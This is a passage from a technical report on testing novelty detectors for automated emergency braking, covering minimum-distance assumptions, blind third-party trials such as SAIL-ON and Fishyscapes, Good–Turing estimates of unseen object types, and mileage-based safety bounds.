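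If ordinary inputs form a convex region, every point between two of them is also ordinary, so a detector could accept everything inside the convex hull of its training samples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This fails when the region is a disc and nearly all ordinary inputs lie on its rim, because the hull touches the rim only at the samples and the detector flags nearly every new ordinary input. Requiring the distribution of ordinary inputs to have a density rules this case out, because the rim then has probability zero. Convexity is implausible for raw images anyway, since the point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure.

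The limit on how sharply the density changes is more promising. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the density of novel inputs changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Since it is zero at every ordinary input, it is at most 2r at a distance r from one. The probability that a novel input lies within 0.1 of a given training sample is then at most 2%, so novel inputs cannot cluster tightly around ordinary ones. On the road, however, they might. If a company puts 1,000 identical delivery robots on the pavements of one city, images of them could form a cluster tight enough to violate any modest limit.

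### A minimum distance on a line

Assuming a minimum distance leads to a simple detector, which accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training sample. Suppose each image is reduced to a single number, τ is 0.5, and the training samples lie at 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 5.0. The detector accepts everything from 1.5 to 3.6 and from 4.5 to 5.5.

If every novel input is more than 0.5 from every ordinary input, it is also more than 0.5 from every training sample, because the training samples are ordinary. The detector therefore flags every novel input, giving 100% recall even with these four samples, and nobody has to imagine the novel objects beforehand. For example, a novel object at 4.0 is 0.9 from the nearest sample, and one at 7.0 is 2.0 away.

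The small sample causes false alarms instead. An ordinary input at 5.8 is 0.8 from the nearest sample, so the detector flags it. More training data would fill such gaps.

The guarantee fails for a novel object at 3.4, which the detector accepts because it is only 0.3 from the sample at 3.1. Recall on a population of such objects would be zero. When the assumption is false, more training data can make detection worse. The detector at first flags a novel object at 6.2 because it is 1.2 from the nearest sample. After the developers add the ordinary input at 5.8 to the training data, the object is only 0.4 from a sample, and the detector accepts it.

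Choosing a smaller τ is safer but requires more data. With τ at 0.2, the detector would catch the object at 3.4, but it would need at least 25 samples to cover a stretch of ordinary inputs 10 units long, compared with 10 when τ is 0.5. The extra data needed grows steeply with the number of features. Halving τ doubles the number of samples needed on a line, but with ten independent features it multiplies the number by roughly 1,000. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which reduces the number of samples needed, though nobody knows by how much for a given road.

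One popular practical detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space. According to Fang and colleagues, its risk approaches the best possible when outliers are at least some minimum distance from the known classes, the input space is bounded in a suitable sense, and the known classes are themselves learnable.

The guarantee depends on τ, which the engineers cannot get from their test. Suppose the closest of their 1,000 outliers lies 0.8 from a training sample. This shows that the minimum distance is at most 0.8. A closer outlier would lower that upper bound, but no number of distant ones can show that the next new object will be at least 0.5 away. The engineers could make the weaker claim that 99% of new objects on the road lie further than τ from every training sample. But for this detector, that percentage is its recall on the road,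 which is what they were trying to find out.

To establish a minimum distance without listing outliers, Garov and Chaudhuri would need a reason why the detector must represent new objects differently from familiar ones. They consider it plausible that a suitably trained network separates ordinary from novel inputs in its feature space, though this is clearly false for some networks.

### When a new object shares the features of a known one

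Some detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose. Others measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures novelty, so a new object can score as normal on both.

In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. To separate cats from the other two classes, a network can rely on fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. Training did not reward the network for learning features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two ended up in largely the same part of feature space. A standard detector based on distance to the training classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance. If a dog and a cat had exactly the same features, the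 minimum distance between dogs and cats in that feature space would be zero, and any detector that uses only those features would give both animals the same score, whatever its threshold or scoring formula.

The same could happen in a braking system. A network that learns to tell pedestrians from everything else in its training images may rely on an upright outline with a head and two legs. A shop mannequin on a trailer has these features too, so the network could mistake it for a pedestrian.

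Larger networks have richer features, and Li and colleagues tried to measure how much this helps detect outliers. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary images and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers to train on. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet images, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this gap irreducible, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images. Still, actual detectors did worse than the linear classifier.

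They also found that a detector could improve by more than 10 points on average if it used only the most informative directions in feature space. But the best directions for one outlier set made detection worse on others, much as Lee and Kang found when they fitted detectors to particular datasets. An engineer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the next outlier will be.

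A network can be uncertain about ordinary images and confident about outliers, so detectors based on uncertainty make both kinds of error. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which gives a network good reason to be uncertain about them. The detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. In tests with 14 networks, they accepted over 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of ordinary images. In one of the paper's examples, the detectors did no better than chance on the texture class "striped". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found many zebras in that class, and a network trained on zebras should be confident about them.

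Adding an "anything else" class trains the network to detect novelty directly, but requires examples of novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another alternative is to model how probable each image is under the ordinary data and flag the improbable ones. Like SMIRK's autoencoder, this doesn't depend on class labels. Li and colleagues object that a better model of ordinary data can be a worse detector. In their example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2. An accurate model flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 86%. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags the largest values and reaches 92%.

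The wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the outliers lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be about 8%, while the accurate model's would still be 86%. The accurate model is the better choice for an engineer who doesn't know where outliers will appear. The example shows that no detector is best for every outlier population, but it doesn't show that modelling ordinary data is a mistake.

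Feature distance can be useful without being the same thing as novelty, if new objects usually have unusual features. The broader criticism that detectors measure the wrong thing is therefore also less damaging than it sounds. The dogs show that engineers cannot assume new objects will have unusual features, and they suggest that failures should be expected among new objects that share whatever the network uses to recognise a known class.

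### Worst cases and typical novelty

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases. They guarantee that a bad outlier population exists, but the car may never meet it. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the theory in effect lets an adversary choose the domain after seeing the learning algorithm, while ordinary tests of detectors involve no such adversary. They suggest that average-case analysis might explain why detectors work better in practice than one would expect from the theorems.

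This is a reasonable reply, since nobody designs new road objects to fool a particular camera system. But the average depends on how likely each kind of novel object is. The detector on the line accepts 3.1 of the 10 units between 0 and 10. If novel objects are spread evenly over that range, average recall is 69%. If half of them are spread evenly and the other half are slight variations on ordinary objects that all fall inside the accepted region, average recall is about 35%.

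Weighting all possible images equally would be far too generous to the detector. Almost every random combination of pixel values looks like television static, so a detector could reach nearly 100% by flagging static. But many new objects on roads are variations on familiar ones. Anyone who relies on the average-case reply must therefore specify which novel objects occur and how often, show that the detector catches most of them when they are weighted by those frequencies, and give evidence that the frequencies match the roads where the car will drive.

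The weights also have to reflect danger, which puts more weight on the worst cases even without an adversary. Objects that cause ghost braking are likely to have features similar to a pedestrian's. Suppose a car meets 1,000 novel objects, of which 900 look nothing like people and 100 resemble them. The detector flags 99% of the first group and half of the second, so its overall recall is 94%. Now suppose the network mistakes 1% of the first group and 60% of the second for pedestrians, and that within each group the detector flags the same share of mistaken objects as of the rest. Without a detector, the car would brake for 69 of the objects. The detector flags about 39 of those, a recall of 56% on the objects that could cause an accident.

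## Tests whose outliers are hidden from the developer

The braking engineers cannot list the objects they have failed to think of, but somebody else may be able to. In a blind trial, a third party chooses the outliers and hides them until the developers have frozen the detector. This answers premise 2 of the circularity argument, because although somebody anticipated every item in the test set, the developers need not have.

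### How to run a blind trial

The developers first finalize everything that affects the result, including the threshold, and hand over a copy of the detector that they can no longer change. The third-party testers then work without contact with the developers, and ideally neither side knows what the other is doing. If the testers knew that the detector was an autoencoder, they could fill the test with smooth plastic sheets or leave them all out, and either choice would change the recall.

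The developers and the testers have to agree on the scoring before the test, without the testers revealing the outliers. They need to set a maximum false-alarm rate, decide whether recall counts images or objects, and agree on how to score borderline cases, such as a person in a mascot costume. If they settle these after seeing the results, the developers will probably argue for whichever reading suits their detector.

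A hidden test set works properly only once, because developers who learn the scores of several versions of a detector can keep the one that scores best, even if they never see the images. Once the testers disclose the outliers so that developers can learn from them, those kinds of outlier become known unknowns, and the next test needs new ones.

### SAIL-ON

The US defence research agency built a whole programme around this separation. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the people who develop a solution also create the novelty they test it on. According to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, the programme ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built AI agents and six built tests, with a firewall between the two groups. (One of the paper's four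 authors, Ted Senator, managed the programme at its start, so this is partly an account from the inside.)

The tests included image recognition and several games, among them Monopoly. An agent plays a series of games, and at some point the testers change something, for example by adding dice or giving a street a new colour. The agent has to signal that it has noticed. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe how they ran these tests around 2020. They had 45 to 50 of these changes, or novelties. They published a generator with examples for practice and kept the evaluation generator secret. From time to time they released a few used novelties so that the teams could improve, then tested the agents on the rest.

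In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results in one of these evaluations, where it was the best on most measures. Each trial consisted of 100 games and counted as a correct detection if the agent signalled after the change and never before it. The table gives the share of trials with a correct detection, with the best competitor's share in brackets.

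| What the testers changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, such as a new type of property or action | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Attributes, such as rents or mortgage rates | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Representation, such as the order of properties on the board | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

These figures combine misses with false alarms, so they are not recall. If an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games and the change comes in game 50, there is a 39% chance that a false alarm has already ruined the trial.

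The differences between the rows are more informative. The agent probably did so well on attributes because it kept a record of the values it expected, such as rents and the probabilities of dice rolls, and compared them with what it observed. Its builders had anticipated that some values would change, though they did not know which.

The developers also knew the categories of novelty, because DARPA's call required the teams on both sides to update a common hierarchy of them. Holder and colleagues write that the programme wanted novelties that were unknown and unknowable to an agent's designer, but "unknowable" is too strong for new examples of categories that the designers had helped to define. The equivalent for a car's detector would be to tell its developers that the test will include animals, lost cargo and unusual vehicles, without saying which ones.

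Even so, hiding the examples seems to have made the test harder. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a later Monopoly evaluation with more than 60 novelties, in which the developers hadn't seen the novelties and the testers knew nothing about the agent's design. The paper reports that the agent had detected novelty excellently in its developers' own tests but missed 20% of the hard novelties in the external ones. The external novelties may have been more difficult, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from hiding them.

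On the hard changes of representation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent made a correct detection in only 32% of trials but won 82% of its games, more than the 76% it won without any novelty. Holder and colleagues likewise found that reacting well to novelty does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Similarly, a car that handles an unfamiliar object correctly doesn't need to flag it, because the scenario is already in Area 4.

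Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall makes it difficult for reviewers to verify results, because the tests are secret. It also doesn't fully prevent cheating. Kejriwal and Thomas had to trust the teams not to detect novelty from irrelevant technical cues in the software.

SAIL-ON's scoring ended with the programme, and its results are of little use for judging camera-based detectors. A Monopoly agent can watch several games before deciding that the dice are biased, but an emergency braking system has a few seconds at most.

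### Fishyscapes

Blind testing for driving scenes began in 2019 with *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues), in which a detector gives every pixel of a street image an abnormality score. Blum and colleagues hide most of the outliers so that developers cannot train a detector to recognise them. Developers submit a program, and Blum and colleagues run it on three sets of images.

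| Set | Outliers | Public images | Hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Objects from Pascal-VOC, pasted into street scenes | 30 | 1,000 |
| Lost & Found | Real objects in front of a car | 100 | 275 |
| Web | Objects from the internet, pasted into street scenes | None | All, with a new version planned every three months |

The images in the first two sets are hidden, but developers can still largely find out what kinds of outlier they contain. The paper lists the classes in Static, which include cats, sofas and aeroplanes. The photographs in Lost & Found come from a dataset that was already public, and Blum and colleagues added detailed labels to them.

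Developers can also tune on the public images. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) describes choosing among versions of a detector by their results on the public images and then submitting the code for the hidden test. This follows the rules, but it resembles Lee and Kang's within-dataset protocol and may inflate the result in the same way.

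Web is much closer to a blind trial. A script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures that match a list of keywords, so a submitted program can be tested on images that did not exist when its developers finished it. Blum and colleagues have not seen these images in advance either, though they wrote the keywords and remove unsuitable pictures by hand. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes Web as completely withheld.

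The benchmark's main score is average precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to outliers, averaged over all levels of recall. Between the March and June 2019 versions of Web, the best method fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while a network trained with an extra class for unknown things rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. Blum and colleagues attribute the drop to improvements in how they blend objects into the scene, such as added motion blur. But the objects were also new, and to separate the two causes, they would have had to blend the old objects in the new way as well.

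Scores on the two fixed sets have risen greatly. In 2019 the best average precision was 62.1% on Static and 34.3% on Lost & Found, where random guessing gives 0.3%. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 95.3% and 93.1% for its own method. These results are blind only if they came from the hidden images, and after six years the outliers in both sets are well known in the field. Lost & Found also covers a narrow range of outliers. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which introduced a rival benchmark, they make up 0.23% of the pixels in Lost & Found's public images, compared with 13.8% in one of the rival's sets, and vary much less in size and position. A detector that scores 93% on Lost & Found is very good at finding small objects on the road, but it may do worse on a cow that fills half the picture.

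### Searching a generator for missed outliers

A computer can also choose the hidden outliers in place of a third party. For example, *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* introduced Evaluation-via-Generation in 2022, a method that searches for outliers that a detector confidently accepts as in-distribution. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture.

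The search starts from a random z and repeatedly tries a small change to it. If the new picture has a lower abnormality score f, the search moves there. If the score is higher, it still moves with probability

exp(−(f_new − f_old) / T)

so that it does not get stuck at the first picture that looks more normal than its neighbours. In the experiments T was 1 and the scores were in standard deviations, so the search accepted a step that raised the score by one standard deviation 37% of the time. After 2,000 steps it kept the picture with the lowest score. The experimenters ran 5,000 such searches against each detector.

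The detectors used CIFAR-10 as their in-distribution data, and one generator was trained to generate house numbers like those in SVHN. Six detectors had an AUROC above 99% on the real house numbers, but their AUROC ranged from 17% to 89% on the images that the searches found. The method therefore reveals differences between detectors that the ordinary test does not show, although these detectors are now old.

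The search uses the detector's own scores to choose the outliers, so it is not a blind trial, and its result can be very far from the detector's recall. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 of the generator's pictures, so its recall on random pictures is 99.9%. A search that looked at 2,000 independent random pictures and kept the one the detector scored as most normal would return a missed outlier about 86% of the time, so "recall" on the search results would be only 14%. The real search takes small, directed steps, so its figure would be different, but it would still depend on how much effort went into the search.

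The search is also limited to images the generator can produce. A generator trained on house numbers may produce colours and shapes that nobody has seen, but it won't produce a mannequin on a trailer.

When it found outliers that one detector missed, other detectors of a similar design often missed them too. But outlier exposure and a detector built on a network trained without labels caught most of each other's worst cases. This could be a reason to combine two detectors of different designs, at least for the kinds of outlier the generator can produce.

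### When two teams compare their lists

Third-party human testers can produce a wider range of outliers than a generator, but their range is also limited. A blind trial measures how well a detector handles outliers that the testers imagined and the braking engineers did not. The engineers can count these by depositing their own list of outliers before the trial and comparing it with the testers' list afterwards.

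Suppose each list has 40 kinds of object. If the two teams worked independently and every kind was equally easy to think of, the total number of kinds would be about

40 × 40 / (number of kinds on both lists)

This is the calculation used earlier for two detectors. If 36 kinds are on both lists, the estimated total is 44, the same number the teams have listed between them. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400. The teams have listed 76 of those, so about 324 are on neither list.

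If the lists coincide, the trial includes only four kinds that the engineers had not anticipated, so even a perfect result is weak evidence about unanticipated objects. If the lists hardly overlap, it includes 36 such kinds, enough for a real test. But the small overlap also suggests that most kinds of novelty have occurred to neither team. The trial is therefore most informative about unanticipated objects when the engineers have the most reason to think that many more exist.

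Two teams who read the same accident reports and attended the same courses will produce similar lists, and the formula will then give too low a total. Close agreement is therefore rather weak evidence that the lists are complete. If one team specialises in animals and the other in cargo, the formula will give too high a total. The lists also have to use equally broad categories, or one team's "animal" will not match the other's "deer".

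Suppose the detector flags 27 of the 36 new kinds, or 75%. If these were a random sample of unanticipated kinds, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 89%. But the testers listed whatever kinds occurred to them, and if bizarre, easily flagged objects come to mind first, the 75% is probably too high.

The figure also counts every kind of outlier equally, so recall in operation could be much lower if the car often meets the nine kinds that the detector missed. The trial therefore supports a claim about operation only if the testers' outliers resemble those the car will meet, both in kind and in frequency, and hiding the outliers from the developer does not ensure that.

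Testers can get closer to unknown unknowns by choosing outliers from records instead of imagining them. For example, they could use police reports of objects on motorways in countries where the developers have never worked. Such records over-represent objects that caused trouble, but this may be an advantage in an argument about Area 3, which concerns only hazardous scenarios.

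## Estimating unseen novelty from random driving samples

A random sample of ordinary driving can include objects that neither the developers nor the testers thought of, in roughly the proportions in which cars encounter them. Accident records and testers' imaginations, by contrast, distort how often each kind of object turns up. ISO 21448 gives random sampling a formal role. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires developers to use statistics-based testing to prove that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

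No sample will contain everything, but engineers can estimate from the sample itself how much it lacks.

### Types seen exactly once

Suppose the braking engineers draw 100,000 one-kilometre road segments at random from a year of recorded driving. Annotators label each segment with the type of the most unusual object in it, or with "nothing unusual". They find 500 unusual objects of 160 types, and 40 of these types occur in only one segment each.

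The missing mass is the total probability of all types that have not yet occurred in a sample. Here it is the probability that one more random segment would show a new type. The engineers can estimate it without more driving by treating each segment in turn as if it were the next one.

A sample of ten segments shows how this works. Seven show nothing unusual, two show a deer and one shows a ladder. If we set aside one of the deer segments, the other nine still include a deer, so the segment is not new. If we set aside the ladder, nothing like it remains, so it is new. This happens for one segment out of ten, and the estimate is 1/10. In general, a segment is new compared with the rest exactly when its type occurs once in the whole sample, so

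missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the sample size. For the engineers' campaign this gives 40/100,000, or 0.0004 per segment.

The estimate has almost no bias. Each segment we set aside is a random draw, independent of the other n − 1, so N₁/n equals, on average, the missing mass after n − 1 draws. The last draw lowers the missing mass by at most about 0.37/n on average, which is 4 in a million here.

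Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimator. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing and reports that I. J. Good credited it to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

A missing mass of 0.0004 means one encounter every 2,500 kilometres with a type that the campaign never recorded. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year would have about 60,000 such encounters a year.

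### Recall on first encounters

The same reasoning gives a figure for a detector's recall on new objects. We derived this extension for this report, and it is not a result from the literature on missing mass.

Suppose the engineers froze their detector before the campaign and then ran it on the recordings. Of the 40 objects whose type occurs only once, it flags 28 and misses 12. We set aside each segment in turn as before, but now count it only if its type is new and the detector also misses the object. This is true of 12 segments, so the estimated rate of events that are both new and missed is 12 in 100,000. The estimated recall is

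28 / 40 = 70%

with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%, if we treat the 40 results as independent.

This is the recall on first encounters, events whose type the campaign had not recorded before. The 40 objects are the right ones to use because each would have been a first encounter even if it had come last. Types that occur several times also had a first encounter, but often earlier in the campaign, when common types were still new.

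An object can be new to the campaign and still be on the engineers' list of outliers. To measure recall on unlisted types, the engineers can count every listed type as already seen. Suppose 10 of the 40 types were listed, and the detector flagged all 10. If it also flagged 18 of the 30 unlisted types, its recall on those is 60%, with an interval from about 42% to 75%. Before sampling these 30 objects, the engineers had to allow for any recall on unlisted types from 0% to 100%.

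The estimated rate of hazardous events is much less certain. If the network would mistake 3 of the 12 missed objects for pedestrians, the rate of new, missed and hazardous events is about 3 per 100,000, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 9 per 100,000.

### Conditions on the campaign

The segments have to be independent draws from the driving the car will do. If the engineers pick random roads from a map, they will over-represent quiet lanes. If they use consecutive segments, a stranded boat trailer that appears in three of them counts as a type seen three times, although the car met it only once. N₁ is then too low, and so is the estimated missing mass.

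The campaign's results must not be used to adjust the detector. If the engineers change the threshold after looking at the 40 objects, those objects become tuning data and the 70% is no longer an independent estimate.

The annotators also have to work without seeing the detector's alarms. Otherwise the log would omit the detector's misses, as in the example of the fleet whose novelty was counted with its own detector. Annotation takes a lot of time, almost 1,700 hours for 100,000 segments at one minute each.

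Annotators can still overlook new objects. Suppose they missed 10 more objects of new types because the objects looked ordinary, and the detector missed them too. The rate of new events that the detector missed would be 22 in 100,000, and recall would be 28/50, or 56%. The engineers could have a second group check some of the segments, but objects that look ordinary to one group will often look ordinary to the other.

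### Coarse and fine types

The number of types seen once also depends on the annotators' categories. If they treat each of the 500 unusual objects as its own type, all 500 are types seen once and the estimated missing mass is 0.005. If they use only "animal", "cargo", "vehicle" and "other", each type occurs many times and the estimate is zero.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes a similar effect in data from wearable sensors used to recognise what a person is doing. The estimated share of operation covered by too little data grew sharply as definitions of operational states became more realistic.

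*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) gives a version of the estimator that uses distances instead of categories. An observation counts as new if no other observation lies within a radius r. In the earlier example of four samples on a line, at 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 5.0, two have no neighbour when r is 0.5, so the estimate is 50%. When r is 0.7, only the sample at 5.0 has none, so the estimate is 25%. Someone has to choose the radius, and should do so before the campaign, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that gives a low estimate.

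The engineers can also avoid the choice by counting every unusual object that the detector misses. If it missed 60 of the 500, the rate of missed unusual objects is about 60 in 100,000. Every new object that the detector misses is also a missed unusual object, so the rate of missed new objects cannot exceed the rate of missed unusual objects, however finely the engineers divide the types. But in this example, that limit is five times the estimate of 12 in 100,000.

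### How wrong the estimate can be

For rare types, the standard error of the missing mass estimate is approximately

√(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. That term is there because the missing mass itself varies from sample to sample. If 15 types occur twice, the standard error is √70/100,000, and the 95% interval runs from about 24 to 56 in 100,000.

This is an approximation. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of types are much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates one from the statistical literature. The probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most

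e^(−ε²n)

With n at 100,000, this falls to 5% when ε is about 0.0055, almost 14 times the estimate. To reduce ε to 0.0004, the engineers would need about 19 million segments. Even that number accounts only for variation in the missing mass, not for error in estimating its expected value.

No estimator could improve much on Good–Turing in the worst case. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of Good–Turing is at most 0.617/n, and no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. For 100,000 segments, these correspond to typical errors of 0.0025 and 0.0016. Good–Turing does worst when a large share of segments would still show something new, but a sample with only 40 types seen once is strong evidence against that. I would therefore trust the approximate interval more than the worst-case bounds suggest, provided the draws are independent.

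A small relative error is harder to achieve when the missing mass is tiny. Suppose thousands of rare types have a total probability of 1 in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 segments has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If all the other types appear at least twice, the estimate is then zero, although the true missing mass is 1 in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator is consistent in relative error for all distributions, so some assumption about the rare types is necessary.

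### When to stop sampling

Engineers who check the estimate every week and stop as soon as it looks good are likely to stop when chance has made it look too good. A 95% interval meant for one check can then miss the true value much more than 5% of the time.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound on the probability that the next session brings a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound was developed for software agents and remains valid however often the tester checks the results. For the braking system, such a failure could be an unusual object that the detector misses.

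The method can be described as a game. For each candidate value u of that probability, a gambler bets that new failures are rarer than u. She starts with one euro, and after every session her money changes by the factor

1 + λ(u − Z)

Here Z is 1 if the session brought a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the tester's bet. If the true probability is at least u, she can't expect to profit from her bets, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%. She can reject u if she reaches 20 euros. For example, with u at 0.001 and λ at 1, her money grows by 0.1% in every session without a new kind of failure, and she needs about 3,000 such sessions to reach 20 euros.

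At that stake, the gambler would lose almost all her money on a single new failure, so the method averages over many stakes. It also averages over gamblers who start at different times, because new failures are common early in testing and would ruin anyone who bet from the beginning. On records of real coding agents, the resulting bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one valid for only a single check.

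Li, Hays and colleagues also prove that the probability of an unseen failure eventually falls to zero if the possible outputs are countable, as digital recordings are. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues write in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that it is always possible to find a new type of traffic scenario. The two claims are compatible, because infinitely many types can remain unseen even when their combined probability is very small.

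### How many types remain

That is also why the number of unseen types is harder to estimate than their total probability. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of urn models via Poissonization*, studied this problem for microbes. A small fraction of an environment may contain a vast number of species, so tight bounds on the number of species may be highly uncertain. However, they derive exact prediction intervals for the fraction that belongs to unseen species, assuming only that some species remain undiscovered.

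Engineers might still want to predict how many new types a larger campaign would find. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show that, from n samples, this is possible for a number of further samples proportional to n log n, and that no method can do better without further assumptions. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the engineers could look ahead by roughly a million segments, whereas their fleet drives 150 million kilometres a year.

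To go further, they would have to assume a pattern such as a power law. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026), the predicted number of new types is

S × ((1 + r)^α − 1)

where S is the number of types seen so far, r is the size of the new sample relative to the old one, and α is estimated as N₁/S. With 160 types, 40 of them seen once, α is 0.25. The formula predicts about 30 new types if the engineers double the sample, and about 840 in a year of fleet driving. If α were 0.35, the prediction for the fleet would be about 1,900. A modest error in α more than doubles the answer, and the campaign can't show whether the power law still holds for types a thousand times rarer than any it recorded.

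### The 3/n bound

For the safety of the whole car, there is a more direct method that doesn't need types or recall. The engineers run the complete system for n hours and count hazardous events. If such events occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). This equals 5% when

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

So if no hazardous event occurs in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The gambler's 3,000 sessions followed the same rule, since 3/3,000 is 0.001. The bound is about 4.7/n with one event and about 6.3/n with two.

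The bound also covers unlisted hazards, because if all hazardous events together occur fewer than three times per 10,000 hours, then so do those with causes that nobody thought of. This is the clearest example of how testing can establish something about unknown unknowns.

The bound shrinks slowly. After 100,000 kilometres without a fatal accident, the upper limit is still 3 per 100,000 kilometres, more than 4,000 times the rate of deaths on US roads.

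*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this to self-driving cars. It uses US rates from 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for three goals at 95% confidence and, in brackets, how long 100 cars would take to cover them driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

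| Type of failure | Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | Estimate the rate to within 20% | Have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

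They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Even these figures are optimistic, because the human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The argument assumes that mileage is the only evidence, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini adds that the argument also assumes the system and its use stay the same. Other evidence could reduce the distance needed. For example, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* discusses collecting scenarios from real driving and checking that the car handles each one. This helps only if the collection is nearly complete, and estimating the missing mass is one way to check that.

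### Driverless mileage so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, just under the 275 million in the table.

But the 275 million miles figure applies only if there are no fatal crashes. With one, the upper bound at Waymo's mileage would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human figure. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report. Whether the system failed is debatable, but Waymo's own comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

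The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure works out to about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That total includes any serious crashes caused by objects that nobody at Waymo anticipated, so the bound applies to them too, if the conditions behind it hold.

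An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

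These figures cover a whole service, with several safeguards and remote staff who can advise the car. They can't show how much a novelty detector contributed, or whether the service had one.

### Changing roads and software

All these estimates apply only to the roads and period that the sample covers. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snow, so the data provide no evidence about driving in snow. Roads also change, and a crash count can miss the problems that result. *Data* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

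Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to correct for known differences between the sample and later use. If winter makes up 10% of the recordings but 25% of future driving, engineers can give each winter segment a weight of 2.5. But weighting can't account for a delivery robot that went on sale after recording ended, because it appears in none of the segments.

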